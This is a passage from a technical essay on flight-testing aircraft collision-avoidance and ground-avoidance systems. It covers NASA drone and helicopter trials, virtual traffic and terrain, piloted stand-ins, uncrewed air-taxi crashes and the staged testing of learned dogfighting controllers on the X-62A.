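Valkov and colleagues blame the haze, the complexity of the run, and crews concentrating on their displays. They judge that the planned paths, half a nautical mile apart laterally, kept the aircraft adequately safe, but say that a team should not rely on planned paths alone. The rule had worked nine days earlier, when a crew lost sight of the other aircraft and the run ended.

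Two aircraft flying head-on at 150 knots each close the last nautical mile between them in 12 seconds, so the team moved the warning earlier. Before each run, the conductor announced whether it required visual contact. During the run, the conductor read out the distances over the radio and called "Check visual" at 1.5 nautical miles. This gave the crews about five seconds to find the other aircraft or abort. The team recorded no further violations.

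A related problem arose in August, when a pilot's call of "negative visual" left the control room unsure whether the crew had seen the other aircraft. After that, crews called only when they could see it. Such a rule is safest if silence ends the run, because a crew too busy to look outside is probably also too busy to say so.

### When the gap is too wide to raise an alert

On 24 June, the team flew three climbing or descending encounters to trigger TCAS instructions. The aircraft ended up 800 to 1,000 feet apart, and TCAS issued none. The crews changed one aircraft's starting altitude by 500 feet and repeated the runs with a gap of about 500 feet. TCAS then issued an instruction in all three.

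In a second series that summer, a piloted T-34C trainer stood in for the drone. A pilot on the ground steered it through a mixture of real and simulated traffic and talked to simulated air traffic control, while a pilot on board stayed ready to avoid a collision. The team planned 400 feet of vertical separation from the real intruders, which in some runs was again too much to trigger the alert under test. Valkov and colleagues say that 300 or 200 feet would have produced more of the alerts they wanted.

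For this series, the team also had permission to skip the half-hour altimeter calibration, partly because every aircraft had a pilot on board who could see the others. That may have been reasonable for safety, but altimeter errors can widen a gap as well as narrow it. If both altimeters had the maximum legal error, a planned separation of 400 feet could have been 550 feet.

Only 18 of the 24 live encounters on the three data flights gave the researchers what they needed. The planned separation was one cause, but high winds and frozen traffic data also spoiled runs. NASA cancelled the remaining seven flights. Even when everything else works, a run without an alert is hard to interpret, because the software may have missed a threat or correctly determined that 400 feet was enough.

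Some of the runs for one detect-and-avoid system, AutoResolver, avoided this dilemma by keeping the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart. The software applied an artificial offset that made them appear to be at the same height, so it had to resolve an apparent collision while the real aircraft remained well separated. This method works for software that receives the intruder's height as a number engineers can change, but not for a pilot looking out of the window.

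### Two helicopters over Long Island Sound

Eight years later, NASA flew the first tests of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X, with the manufacturer Sikorsky and the US military research agency DARPA. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* dates the flights to October 2023 in its abstract but to October 2024 in its text. The abstract is right, because NASA's report on the campaign, *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* by Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, was published in August 2024 and reports that testing ended in October 2023. A NASA photograph of the two helicopters over the Sound, which McNabb (2024) reproduces in *Scott Howe on NASA’s Innovative Leap in Autonomy Software for Sikorsky Helicopters*, is dated 26 October 2023.

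The ownship was a modified Sikorsky S-76B, and the intruder was a modified Black Hawk. Each carried a NASA test pilot and a Sikorsky safety pilot. In the runs at 90 knots, both helicopters followed computer-controlled paths that specified their positions at each moment. Baccheschi and colleagues found these encounters "highly predictable, repeatable". In the other runs, the ownship flew at 20 knots. The software couldn't fly those paths reliably, so the pilots set up the encounters by hand and often had to repeat them.

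The planned gaps were much smaller than in Flight Test 3. The paths passed at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart sideways and 150 feet apart vertically, or 0.2 nautical miles apart sideways if the helicopters were at the same height. The test conductor had to call "Knock it off" to end the run if the crews had no visual contact when the helicopters were 0.75 nautical miles apart, or if the helicopters were not moving apart by the time they were within 0.25 nautical miles of each other. In a head-on run at 90 knots each, the helicopters reach those distances about 15 seconds and 5 seconds before they meet.

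ACAS Xr has one mode for pilots on board and another for remote pilots. Both can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb" or "Turn right" that the pilot should follow at once. The remote-pilot mode can also issue an earlier caution, which shows the directions to avoid and lets the pilot choose a manoeuvre. For some cards, the team set the software to treat the intruder as traffic near an airport or in dense city airspace. The software then gives no cautions and waits longer before issuing an advisory.

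| Type of run | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard-pilot mode, 90 knots | 8 | 8 runs with an advisory |
| Onboard-pilot mode, 20 knots | 4 | 3 runs with an advisory, 1 run dropped |
| Remote-pilot mode, ordinary airspace, 90 knots | 7 | 7 cautions, no advisories |
| Remote-pilot mode, ordinary airspace, 20 knots | 4 | 4 cautions, 1 run with an advisory |
| Remote-pilot mode, airport setting | 5 | 5 runs with an advisory |
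| Remote-pilot mode, dense-traffic setting | 5 | 5 runs with an advisory |

The team dropped one of the 33 cards because the ownship flew the wrong route. ACAS Xr gave an alert in each of the other 32 runs. Two of these should have produced only a mild "Traffic, Monitor" alert, because the intruder was meant to pass 500 feet above or below, but both alerts escalated to cautions. The threshold for a caution is 450 feet, so a deviation of just over 50 feet was enough to trigger one. The pilots began to doubt whether the milder alert was useful.

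Pilots also complained that in one run ACAS Xr turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, until it was flying in the same direction as the intruder, and that in two others the software gave commands to climb, then level off, then climb again. In the onboard-pilot mode, pilots took almost seven seconds on average to start responding to advisories at 20 knots, compared with two seconds in the 90-knot runs they flew by hand. Rorie and Smith attribute the delay partly to the work of setting up the encounter and partly to the lack of a spoken instruction to accelerate. Each group had only two or three responses, which is too few to measure how fast pilots react, but the difference is worth investigating.

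No run ended in a near mid-air collision, but the planned paths alone could account for this. A near mid-air collision would have required the helicopters to pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the planned paths never came closer than about 600 feet. A helicopter that ignored every alert and held its path exactly would also have avoided one.

In the airport and dense-traffic runs, the helicopters passed an average of 0.09 nautical miles apart horizontally, almost exactly the scripted offset. The vertical distances averaged 567 and 671 feet, far more than the 150 feet the rules required, so ACAS Xr's manoeuvres probably provided most of that separation.

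The conditions were also easier than those in service. The intruder broadcast its position. The airport and dense-traffic runs took place over open water, so the pilots found it hard to judge whether the alerts would suit a real airport. Others have since filled some of these gaps. Sagetech, an avionics company, flew a prototype ACAS Xr with radar on board and on the ground. In tests for the FAA, Reliable Robotics flew its automated Caravan with a Cessna 182 as the intruder and found that ACAS X behaved differently in en-route and airport airspace, according to Flying's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*.

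### Doing nothing and doing the wrong thing

Two of the slow runs show what planned separation can protect against. In one, a pilot was so busy setting up the encounter that he missed the caution. Unsure what to do, he waited until ACAS Xr issued an advisory, then followed it. The helicopters stayed well clear, which in ordinary airspace means about 4,000 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with extra room for aircraft closing quickly.

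In the other run, the intruder was overtaking the ownship. The pilot responded promptly to the caution but climbed towards the intruder by mistake before descending. This was the only run of the series in which the helicopters failed to stay well clear. They had stayed farther apart in the run where the pilot did nothing at first.

An offset keeps two aircraft on paths that miss each other if neither manoeuvres, but a wrong manoeuvre can use it up quickly. Suppose two helicopters are approaching head-on at 90 knots each, and one starts climbing towards the other at 500 feet per minute when they are a nautical mile apart. They close that distance in 20 seconds, during which the helicopter climbs 167 feet, more than the 150-foot vertical offset. A standard turn of 3 degrees per second towards the other helicopter's path would use up the 600-foot sideways offset in about 13 seconds.

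The final abort point would come too late to help much. At 0.25 nautical miles, the helicopters have five seconds left, and a climb of 500 feet per minute changes a helicopter's height by about 40 feet in that time. A better abort rule would depend on the direction of the manoeuvre rather than the distance between the aircraft. Flight Test 3 had such a rule for Ikhana's automatic manoeuvres, and its second series also barred the ownship from deliberately climbing or descending towards a real intruder in the last minute.

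The software can also issue the wrong instruction. In one head-on run with the dense-traffic setting, the Black Hawk was descending towards the ownship's altitude. ACAS Xr issued an instruction to descend, which the pilot followed, and then an instruction to level off while the Black Hawk was still coming down. The test conductor called "Knock it off" to abort the run. The abort was clearly right, but it prevented the test from showing whether ACAS Xr would have changed its instruction in time, or whether the pilot would have refused to stay level.

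### Why pilots refused in the simulator but not in the air

Pilots followed the advisories in all 22 flight encounters that produced them, including advisories they considered unacceptable. Rorie and Smith contrast this with simulation, where pilots had refused up to 40 percent of advisories. That figure matches one result in *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, a study by Rorie, Smith and colleagues in which six helicopter pilots each flew 60 encounters in a full-motion simulator. In most conditions, the pilots refused or only partly followed 11 to 18 percent of the advisories. When they hovered in the remote-pilot mode, the rate rose to 40 percent according to the abstract, or 46 percent according to the detailed results.

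In every refusal in that condition, ACAS Xr instructed the pilots to descend, but they levelled off or climbed because the ground was close. The simulated encounters began between 500 and 1,500 feet above sea level. In the onboard-pilot mode, ACAS Xr gives no instruction to descend below 750 feet above the ground. In the remote-pilot mode, it treats the ground as another intruder and may continue a descent below that height.

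The real helicopters flew over water and never below 1,500 feet. The minimum altitude was a sensible precaution with an experimental system, but it kept the pilots away from the kind of nearby terrain that had caused the refusals. Although the flights used a newer version of the software, they therefore can't show whether pilots would now obey an instruction to descend near the ground.

The floor explains only part of the difference. In the simulated approaches to landing, 82 percent of the refusals came from pilots who climbed or descended when ACAS Xr told them to level off. ACAS Xr happened not to give that instruction in the flights that imitated an approach. An earlier simulator study by Smith (2023) found that some pilots rejected updated turn instructions because they thought they had already turned enough. The NASA pilots let the 122-degree turn continue, but they had the other helicopter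 in sight and knew they were in a controlled test.

In more than half of the flight encounters with an advisory, the helicopter also carried out the manoeuvre automatically, so the pilot had to interrupt it to refuse. In the larger simulator study, pilots flew every manoeuvre by hand. Chance may also have played a part. If pilots refused 11 percent of advisories, the lowest rate in the simulator, there would still be about a one in thirteen chance of seeing no refusals in 22 encounters.

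A safety margin can thus remove the effect that the test is meant to reveal. In Flight Test 3, the operations team could recognise the problem because an expected alert failed to appear. In the helicopter flights, the margin produced a good result, and without the earlier simulations, the absence of refusals could easily have been taken as proof that pilots trusted the system.

Flying lower would make the terrain a factor again, but the helicopter could hit it. The team could instead keep the helicopter at 1,500 feet and raise the ground in the software, much as some AutoResolver runs changed the intruder's apparent height. ACAS Xr would then issue instructions as if the ground were near. But the pilot would still see the ground 1,500 feet below, and in the simulator, seeing the ground close by had made pilots refuse instructions.

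## Using virtual traffic, virtual terrain and aircraft with nobody on board

When a team adds a virtual hill in software, the helicopter, its controls and the wind are still real. Teams also use virtual traffic this way. When the danger lies in the aircraft itself, they can fly it with nobody on board. Each replacement leaves something out of the test, so the team needs another way to find out whether the omission affected the result.

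| Replacement | What stays real | What the test loses | How to check the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated intruder | The ownship, its controls, the wind | Sensor errors, wake, some delays, the other crew's mistakes | Repeat some runs with a real intruder |
| Raised or shifted digital ground | The ownship and its escape manoeuvre | Map errors, air disturbed by hills, the sight of the ground | Fly low over real terrain and compare it with the map |
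| Piloted stand-in for an uncrewed aircraft | The software and the air | The final airframe and its backup systems | Fly the same manoeuvres in both aircraft |
| Scale model | The shape and the control logic | Full-size weight, speed and timing | Compare with data from the full-size aircraft |
| Nobody on board | The aircraft and the forces on it | A pilot's senses and quick takeover | Add a crew once the aircraft has proved itself |

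### The path of a simulated intruder

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real aircraft, simulators flown by people, and aircraft that exist only in a computer. Engineers often call both simulated kinds "virtual traffic". A simulated intruder typically reaches the aircraft's software as follows:

1. A program calculates the intruder's position and velocity, often once a second.
2. It writes them into a message.
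3. A radio link carries the message to the aircraft, or a computer on board plays it back.
4. Other software converts the message into a track, the same kind of record that a radar or receiver would produce.
5. The system under test reads the track and plans a manoeuvre, which the real aircraft flies.

To track a real intruder, a radar must detect it, separate it from birds and hills, and recognise it again on the next sweep. A simulated intruder bypasses these steps, so the software receives a complete and accurate track of an aircraft that a real sensor might have found late or not at all. NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) describes tests that simulated no sensor noise. The team also manually set the flag that marked an intruder as "non-cooperative", meaning that it did not broadcast its position.

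A simulated jet leaves no wake either, so an escape path that passes just behind it looks harmless.

Delays in a virtual test can be shorter or longer than those in real flight. Playing back virtual traffic on board avoids the delays and lost messages of a radio link, while a simulator in another city may add delays that the aircraft would never meet in service. Two aircraft closing at 180 knots get about 120 feet closer during a 0.4-second delay. NASA analysed both the delays between its Ames and Armstrong research centres and the timing of the simulated traffic for one of its live and virtual networks. Without such measurements, engineers can't tell whether a late manoeuvre came from the system under test or from the network.

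Studies done wholly in simulation have a similar weakness. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation of collision-avoidance systems has taken only limited account of sensor errors and differences between pilots. A test team can make the simulation somewhat more realistic by recording the delays, errors and gaps in a real sensor's reports and adding similar ones to the simulated track, but this covers only the errors the team has already seen.

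### An imaginary Dallas over Long Island Sound

NASA's helicopter flights of October 2023 tested the Autonomous Operations Planner as well as ACAS Xr. The planner looks for conflicts up to three minutes ahead and offers the pilot new routes around them. *Designing a Flight Test of a Flight Path Management System*, by Nelson, Ballin and colleagues, describes how the two helicopters stood in for air taxis over a crowded city.

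No city has hundreds of air taxis yet, so the team moved a simulation of a future Dallas–Fort Worth, with its landing sites, routes and closed airspace, to the test area off Connecticut. About 250 simulated aircraft flew at any one time. Software played back their positions to the ownship once a second and supplied their planned routes. The real Black Hawk created most of the conflicts, and the simulated traffic limited the ways to resolve them.

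The team planned each encounter so that the helicopters would pass at least 0.2 nautical miles (about 1,200 feet) apart. The planner treated them as too close if they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 450 feet apart vertically, so they could keep a safe distance and still create a conflict for it to solve. This addresses the problem in the 2015 drone flights, where wide gaps often failed to trigger an alert, but it suits a planner that works minutes ahead better than a system that acts at the last moment.

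Avoiding a virtual aircraft could still send the helicopter towards a real one. The team ended a run if an aircraft that wasn't part of the test came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically, unless it was clearly on a harmless course.

In eight sorties, the team completed 34 test points, and the planner detected and resolved every expected conflict with the Black Hawk. This is good evidence that the planner worked on a real aircraft with real wind and navigation errors, but weaker evidence that it would work in crowded skies. The planner relied on other aircraft keeping to their shared routes for the whole flight, which recorded traffic does unusually well. The team had also removed any virtual aircraft that would have conflicted with the ownship before it met the Black Hawk. In one group of tests, the Black Hawk suddenly changed its plan at close range, but the team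 had time for only two of these manoeuvres.

Nelson and colleagues tried to overload the planner with two or three times the normal traffic, but the traffic generator ran out of places for the simulated aircraft to take off and land. The density rose by only 32 percent, to about 330 aircraft. The planner had no visible difficulty at that density, so its breaking point is still unknown.

### The drone that the radar never saw

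Reliable Robotics flew its detect-and-avoid campaign at Hollister, California, in August 2025 and announced the end of the contract in April 2026. A remote pilot about 50 miles away commanded the company's Caravan, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) mentions "simulated aircraft" among its highlights, but the intruders in the air were a real Cessna 182 and a real small drone.

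The Caravan flew instrument approaches while the Cessna followed a scripted path towards it, with a planned minimum distance of 2,500 feet. ACAS Xr, running on a prototype device made by Sagetech, had no control over the Caravan. The remote pilot noted its guidance and how good it seemed, and the safety pilot kept the aircraft apart. Of 56 encounters, 52 matched the planned geometry closely enough to count.

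The guidance was often poor. The remote pilot judged that 31 encounters needed an alert or guidance. According to Reliable Robotics' final report to the FAA, the system responded appropriately in 21 of these and gave no response in four. The pilot rated the timing as too late in eight. In one encounter, the guidance would have taken the Caravan towards or into terrain. Although these are a pilot's judgements rather than measured miss distances, responding appropriately about two-thirds of the time isn't enough for the system to be relied on for safety.

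Before the flights, the same equipment had responded promptly and appropriately to simulated intruders in laboratory tests. The device received those intruders as broadcast positions or ground-radar tracks. In flight, most of the tracks came from the Cessna's Mode C transponder, an older type that replies with its altitude but not its position. The receiver could estimate distance from how long the reply took, but its antenna could not determine direction. In most encounters, the distance was wrong by thousands of feet and the altitude by hundreds.

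The laboratory tests had never used the Mode C path, so they also missed that Sagetech had not implemented ACAS X's airport rules for Mode C tracks. The trade press reported that the device behaved differently en route and near the airport, but the final report says that it did not follow the airport logic, so these flights are poor evidence that the logic works.

Reliable Robotics suspects that the bad Mode C data caused much of the poor guidance, though it hasn't proved this. The radio link also differed from laboratory conditions, delivering only 91.6 percent of the messages carrying radar tracks to the Caravan, with an average delay of 0.41 seconds. On one approach, it repeatedly dropped out in the same places, for up to a few seconds at a time. A simulated intruder played back on board would have avoided both problems.

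The drone flights used a real drone with an artificial altitude. US rules kept the drone below 400 feet, far beneath the Caravan on its approach, so the team added 3,600 feet to the altitude in every track from the ground radar, an offset like the one in the AutoResolver runs. This created a risk, because any other real aircraft on the radar would also appear 3,600 feet too high. The safety pilot could still look out for traffic, and the crew aborted one run because other traffic was in the way.

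The radar did not detect the drone on either attempt. The drone first carried a reflector meant to make it look about as large as a small Cessna on radar, which the team then removed because of strong winds. The team therefore had no track to shift, and ACAS Xr gave no alert. A drone simulated in software would have appeared on the screen every time.

A team therefore learns more from altering one number in a real sensor's output than from creating the whole track. Altering real output also costs more, because someone has to fly the intruder.

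### One real fighter or two

Few published tests allow a direct comparison between real and virtual intruders. The United States and Sweden ran one in 2003 with Auto ACAS, a system for fighters. Unlike the ACAS X family, it waits until the last moment, then takes control from the pilot. *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* (Swihart, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) explains how each aircraft continually predicts the escape manoeuvre it would fly and broadcasts the block of sky it would need. The block allows for the wingspan and for errors in navigation and prediction. The computers choose the pair of escapes that leaves the most room, and start them just before a collision becomes unavoidable.

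Before flying two aircraft together, the team tested an F-16 against virtual targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system* reports that a flight simulator on the ground sent its data to the F-16 through a link identical to the one between real aircraft. The F-16 responded as if a second jet were there. These tests included the radio link but not a second aircraft's navigation errors, its pilot or the risk of hitting it.

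It also allowed many runs per flight. Lockheed Martin (2003) reports 287 runs in six flights, an average of about 48. Its programme manager still wanted a final session with two aircraft to gain enough confidence in the concept. On the first two-aircraft flight, on 7 August, the team set a large miss distance and planned to reduce it gradually.

Flight International reports that 343 of 586 attempted simulated collision runs over the whole programme were "successful". With two real aircraft, 38 percent of runs were "effective", compared with 59 percent when one was virtual. Flight International doesn't define either word. A run may have failed to count because the aircraft missed their starting conditions, because the system acted at the wrong time, or because the aircraft passed closer than the 200 feet the team wanted. The lower rate therefore doesn't establish that the system worked much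 less well against real aircraft. The test team said that the system always prevented a collision, mostly with about 100 feet to spare.

Timing is the most likely explanation. *VISTA F-16 will test airborne safety system* (Dewitte, 2003) quotes a test engineer who said before the flights that a virtual target was easier to place at the right moment than a second aircraft. The numbers fit this explanation rather well. If each aircraft independently reaches the right place at the right time in 59 percent of runs, both will do so in about 35 percent, which is close to 38 percent, though the match could be a coincidence.

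Chance may also have contributed to the lower success rate with two real aircraft. If the 586 attempts include both kinds of run, and "successful" and "effective" mean the same thing, the percentages imply at most 26 runs with two real aircraft. With 26, there would have been 10 successes, compared with 333 in the 560 runs with a virtual aircraft. If the true success rate was 59 percent for both kinds, 10 or fewer successes in 26 runs would occur about once in 36 tries. The percentages also fit 13 real runs with 5 successes, and a result that low would occur about once in nine tries. However, the programme counted 43 sorties in 32 flights, which suggests that two aircraft flew together about 11 times. Even 26 runs would mean only two or three on each of those flights, which seems very few, so the published figures may have been counted another way.

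The system may also have a real weakness. At a combined speed of 900 knots, a tenth of a second's delay left uncorrected by the software produces an error of about 150 feet, which exceeds the 100-foot margin. With two aircraft, both can also depart from their predicted escape paths. A simulated F-16 probably followed its prediction more closely than a real one could.

The team could have separated these explanations by recording each run with two real aircraft, then repeating it with a virtual second aircraft on the recorded path. If the system acted at the same moment both times, the set-up would explain the gap. If it acted later against the real aircraft, the navigation data or the link would need checking.

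In some runs, the system returned control while the fighter was upside down or had its nose 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon. The team recommended that a service version first recover to a safer attitude. A virtual target is enough to find a fault like this, because the fault doesn't depend on the intruder and the real aircraft flies the whole manoeuvre.

### Flying into digital ground

Terrain is easier to replace than traffic because Auto GCAS checks its predicted escape path against a stored map of heights instead of sensing the ground. A team can fly the aircraft towards a real mountain, add a safety buffer above every height on the map, or shift the map so that a digital mountain stands in empty air. If the map shows a valley floor 5,000 feet higher than it is, an aircraft that reaches the mapped floor without pulling up is still 5,000 feet above the real one.

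The main US test programme used real flying on a large scale. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, about 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. The last flight crossed the desert and the Sierra Nevada to check for needless recoveries, flying low enough that an engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor.

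It is less clear whether the team raised the mapped ground for the 1,600 recoveries. The Air Force announcement gives the source of the maps, but not whether the team added height to them or how much. Swihart and colleagues describe an adjustable buffer above the map in an earlier version of the system, so adding height was possible. The number of recoveries is strong evidence that the aircraft could detect a predicted impact and fly the recovery, but outsiders can't determine from it how close the aircraft came to real terrain.

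Two later projects at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested ground-collision avoidance for large aircraft, which can't roll level and pull up at 5 g as a fighter does. The software predicts several escape paths, some straight ahead and some turning. It waits until every path would hit the ground, allowing for a safety margin, and then flies the one with the longest time to impact.

In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) compared versions of the system with three and five paths. A real Learjet flew against digital terrain in what he calls "a simulated environment", and the project had a tool for shifting the aircraft's position on the map. He concluded that three paths could be enough if all three included a climb.

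The follow-up, Have MEDUSA, used five paths. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describes a 200-foot buffer added to the digital terrain, and lists a terrain-shifting tool and a set of "virtual terrain" activations. The buffer helped protect the test crew and gave the software time to calculate and start the escape. In a 10-degree dive at 220 knots, an aircraft loses about 64 feet per second, so 200 feet gives it roughly three seconds.

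When the real Learjet flew against digital terrain, it strayed further from its predicted path over 30 seconds than expected, and the prediction missed the project's accuracy target. A 12-knot wind missing from the prediction would alone move an aircraft about 600 feet in that time. Even so, the Learjet cleared the terrain in every case tested when the software recalculated its paths 12.5 times a second. Frequent updates can compensate for an inaccurate prediction over a longer period, at least until the aircraft is committed to a path.

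Tests with digital terrain can't show whether the map is right. If the map omits a new radio mast or a ridge between two measured points, a test that treats the map as the truth will never reveal the omission. Digital terrain also doesn't produce turbulence or return a radar signal. The early version of Auto GCAS placed the aircraft on the map using a radar altimeter, which measures height above the real ground. If the team raised the terrain on the map, the altimeter reading would conflict with it unless they changed the reading as well.

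A sensible order is to test the escape manoeuvre over virtual terrain first, then fly level at a safe height over real terrain and compare the map with measured heights, and finally make low flights like the one over the Sierra Nevada.

### Stand-ins with pilots, and small copies

Some dangers can't be replaced with simulated ones, because the aircraft or its controller is the part most likely to fail. A team can first test the uncrewed system on an aircraft whose crew can switch the system off. AIN's *ACSS among teams advancing collision avoidance unmanned aircraft* (2017) describes tests of ACAS Xu on a Firebird, which can fly with or without a pilot. The Firebird carried a safety pilot when it met piloted intruder aircraft.

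A stand-in is most convincing when it differs little from the final aircraft. In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, engineers from the light-aircraft maker Pipistrel and the flight-control company Amazilia described a piloted version of a planned uncrewed aircraft, with the same aerodynamics and engine. Electric actuators moved the ordinary mechanical controls through clutches, and a button released the clutches in 50 to 100 milliseconds, leaving the pilot with a familiar light aircraft. The button always worked, but if it had failed, the crew could have cut the power, overpowered the actuators by hand or, at sufficient height, fired a parachute.

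This let the team progress from simple autopilot functions to automatic take-off and landing, and test the ground station and data link without losing the aircraft if either failed. But the piloted version had a slightly different weight distribution and lacked the working backup functions that the uncrewed one would need. The engineers said the missing backups did not affect their results. That is reasonable for flight performance, but the flights can't show whether the uncrewed aircraft would survive a computer failure with no pilot to help. The engineers also raised the obvious objection that the method puts people on board to make an uncrewed aircraft safer to develop.

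A stand-in can also help check a model. NASA flew 49 of 54 planned test points with Proteus, an experimental aircraft that stood in for a drone, and a Gulfstream III. Engineers then planned to compare Proteus's avoidance manoeuvres with the path their simulation had predicted. At Hollister, NASA and the air-taxi company Wisk used a Bell 206 helicopter to tune a ground radar that may later support remotely piloted flights. A radar tuned on a helicopter may still miss something smaller, as the drone at the same airport showed.

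Scale models save money and put nobody on board, but their motions should take less time than those of the full-size aircraft. Gravity is the same for both, so a model at 1/*n* of full size moves like the original only if its speed and the duration of its motions are both reduced by a factor of √*n*. For the 1:8.5 Airbus model discussed earlier, √8.5 is about 2.9, so a roll that takes the airliner three seconds takes the model about one. A software delay of 0.3 seconds would therefore affect the model as much as a delay of nearly 0.9 seconds would affect the airliner. Engineers have to speed up the controller by the same factor, or the model may become unstable for a reason that doesn't apply to the airliner.

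The model's weight should also fall by a factor of *n*³, or about 614, which is difficult with batteries and test equipment on board. Air flows differently over small wings as well, especially near a stall. A scale model is better for comparing two controllers than for measuring how much margin the real aircraft has.

### Two air taxis with empty cockpits

Testers eventually have to fly the full-size aircraft near its limits. Two electric air taxis crashed during such flights with nobody on board. Pilots on the ground were flying both, so the crashes reveal little about autonomous software, but they do show why it is safer to leave the aircraft empty for these tests.

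In February 2022, a Joby prototype crashed in a remote part of California during tests to extend its speed range. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a propeller blade had come off in flight. The crash destroyed the expensive prototype but injured nobody.

Vertical Aerospace lost its VX4 prototype at Cotswold Airport in England in August 2023. The team had deliberately shut down one motor to see whether the aircraft could stay under control in a hover. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that a propeller blade had separated after a bonded joint failed, which the team had not intended to test. Nobody was injured.

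In both cases, the aircraft failed in a way the team was not looking for, but no crew could be hurt because nobody was on board. A virtual intruder aircraft or a digitally raised hill protects against only one chosen hazard, and would not protect a crew if a blade came off. An empty cockpit does not protect people on the ground, who still need distance from the aircraft.

With nobody on board, the team loses a person who might feel a new vibration before it shows on a screen, or notice a smell that no sensor measures. A remote pilot also depends on a radio link that can drop out, as Reliable Robotics' did. If the aircraft will carry a crew in service, the team eventually has to test it with one on board, preferably after the empty aircraft has flown the same manoeuvres without surprises.

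## Raising difficulty in steps: the X-62A air combat flights

Before each step of a build-up, engineers record the result they predict and how far the measured result may differ from it. Without that record, they could not say that a flight brought no surprises. The US Air Force and DARPA raised the difficulty in stages until, in 2023, learned controllers were flying the X-62A in mock dogfights against human pilots. They also kept changing the software, which makes it hard to know how much the early flights showed about the later controllers.

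### Deciding whether to go on

Suppose a learned controller approaches another aircraft from behind at a closing speed of 200 feet per second and has to break off. In simulation, the closest distance averages 3,000 feet, and nearly all runs stay within 100 feet of that when engineers vary the wind and the starting position. The team sets a tolerance of 100 feet and goes on only if

|measured distance − predicted distance| ≤ 100 feet.

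Suppose the predicted closest distance is 3,000 feet, but in flight the aircraft comes within 2,800 feet. Nobody is in danger, but the team has to explain the 200-foot difference. Perhaps the controller reacted one second later than it did in the simulator. If the next test point has a closing speed of 600 feet per second and a predicted closest distance of 1,500 feet, the same delay would reduce that distance to 900 feet, which is below the team's minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

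The team should also stop if the closest distance is 3,200 feet, since that is just as far outside the tolerance. The team has to set the tolerance before the flight, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that fits the result.

The team should also go back a step if a safety trip or an abort ended the run, if the errors grow from one point to the next, even within tolerance, or if someone has changed the software. How far back it goes depends on the cause. After a gust, the team may only need to repeat the point. An error in the simulator could affect every remaining prediction, so engineers have to correct the model, recalculate those predictions and fly the last successful point again. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for learned spacecraft controllers.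 Each stage has criteria for moving on, and if a controller fails outside the simulator, its developers add what the simulation lacked and retrain it.

Someone outside the project should check the decision, since the project's engineers may be tempted to dismiss an awkward result as a bad reading. *Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review, Independent Review, Technical Brief, and Mini-Tech Brief*, a guide from NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, calls for a briefing before each flight of a research aircraft, partly to give engineers time to study the data from the last one. A programme typically needs a new independent review when it enters another phase, plans to exceed an approved limit or makes a major modification to the aircraft. Reviewers who disagree with the majority submit a minority report.

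### Simulated opponents in December 2022

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019, using dogfighting as the test problem. In August 2020, the winner of a competition between learned controllers beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulation. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next but went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more, according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A's safety pilot and safety trips reduced the risk of skipping a stage, but the programme lost a chance to check its simulations against a cheaper aircraft.

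Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the controllers consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, which also lacked a rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Developers added the rule before the live flights. The earlier wins are therefore poor evidence about the controllers that flew, which may have had to avoid the most violent turns.

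Shield AI, one of the developers, describes its entry requirements in *Autonomy for the World*. A controller had to score a kill in more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and be shot down in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the controller flew, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun. After simulation, the software ran on real aircraft hardware on the ground before it flew.

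The X-62A made 12 flights with learned controllers between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its controllers fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while ACE's controllers dogfought computer-generated opponents. Engineers could replace one controller with another in minutes. Because the opponents were simulated, the flights were a sensible setting for trying software from several developers.

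Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the flights revealed no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say in that statement what the differences were. The kind of difference matters in a build-up because a slightly lower top speed would probably be harmless in the next phase, but a delay would become more dangerous as the closing speed rose.

Shield AI does describe one difference from its early test flights. Pilots found that the controller closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance. The company does not publish the rule, but a simple version would be

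closing speed ≤ distance / 10 seconds,

which allows 300 feet per second at 3,000 feet and 150 feet per second at 1,500 feet. Engineers built the pilots' constraint into the training, and Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety, without giving figures. The controller had presumably met the company's entry requirements before these flights, so a high simulated win rate did not guarantee an approach that pilots found acceptable.

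### Nose to nose with a crewed F-16

The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023, according to The Air Current. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacked, and finally met the other jet nose to nose. Starting on the defensive makes sense because the human pilot is the one closing in and can break off. Once the learned controller attacks, its actions also affect how close the aircraft come.

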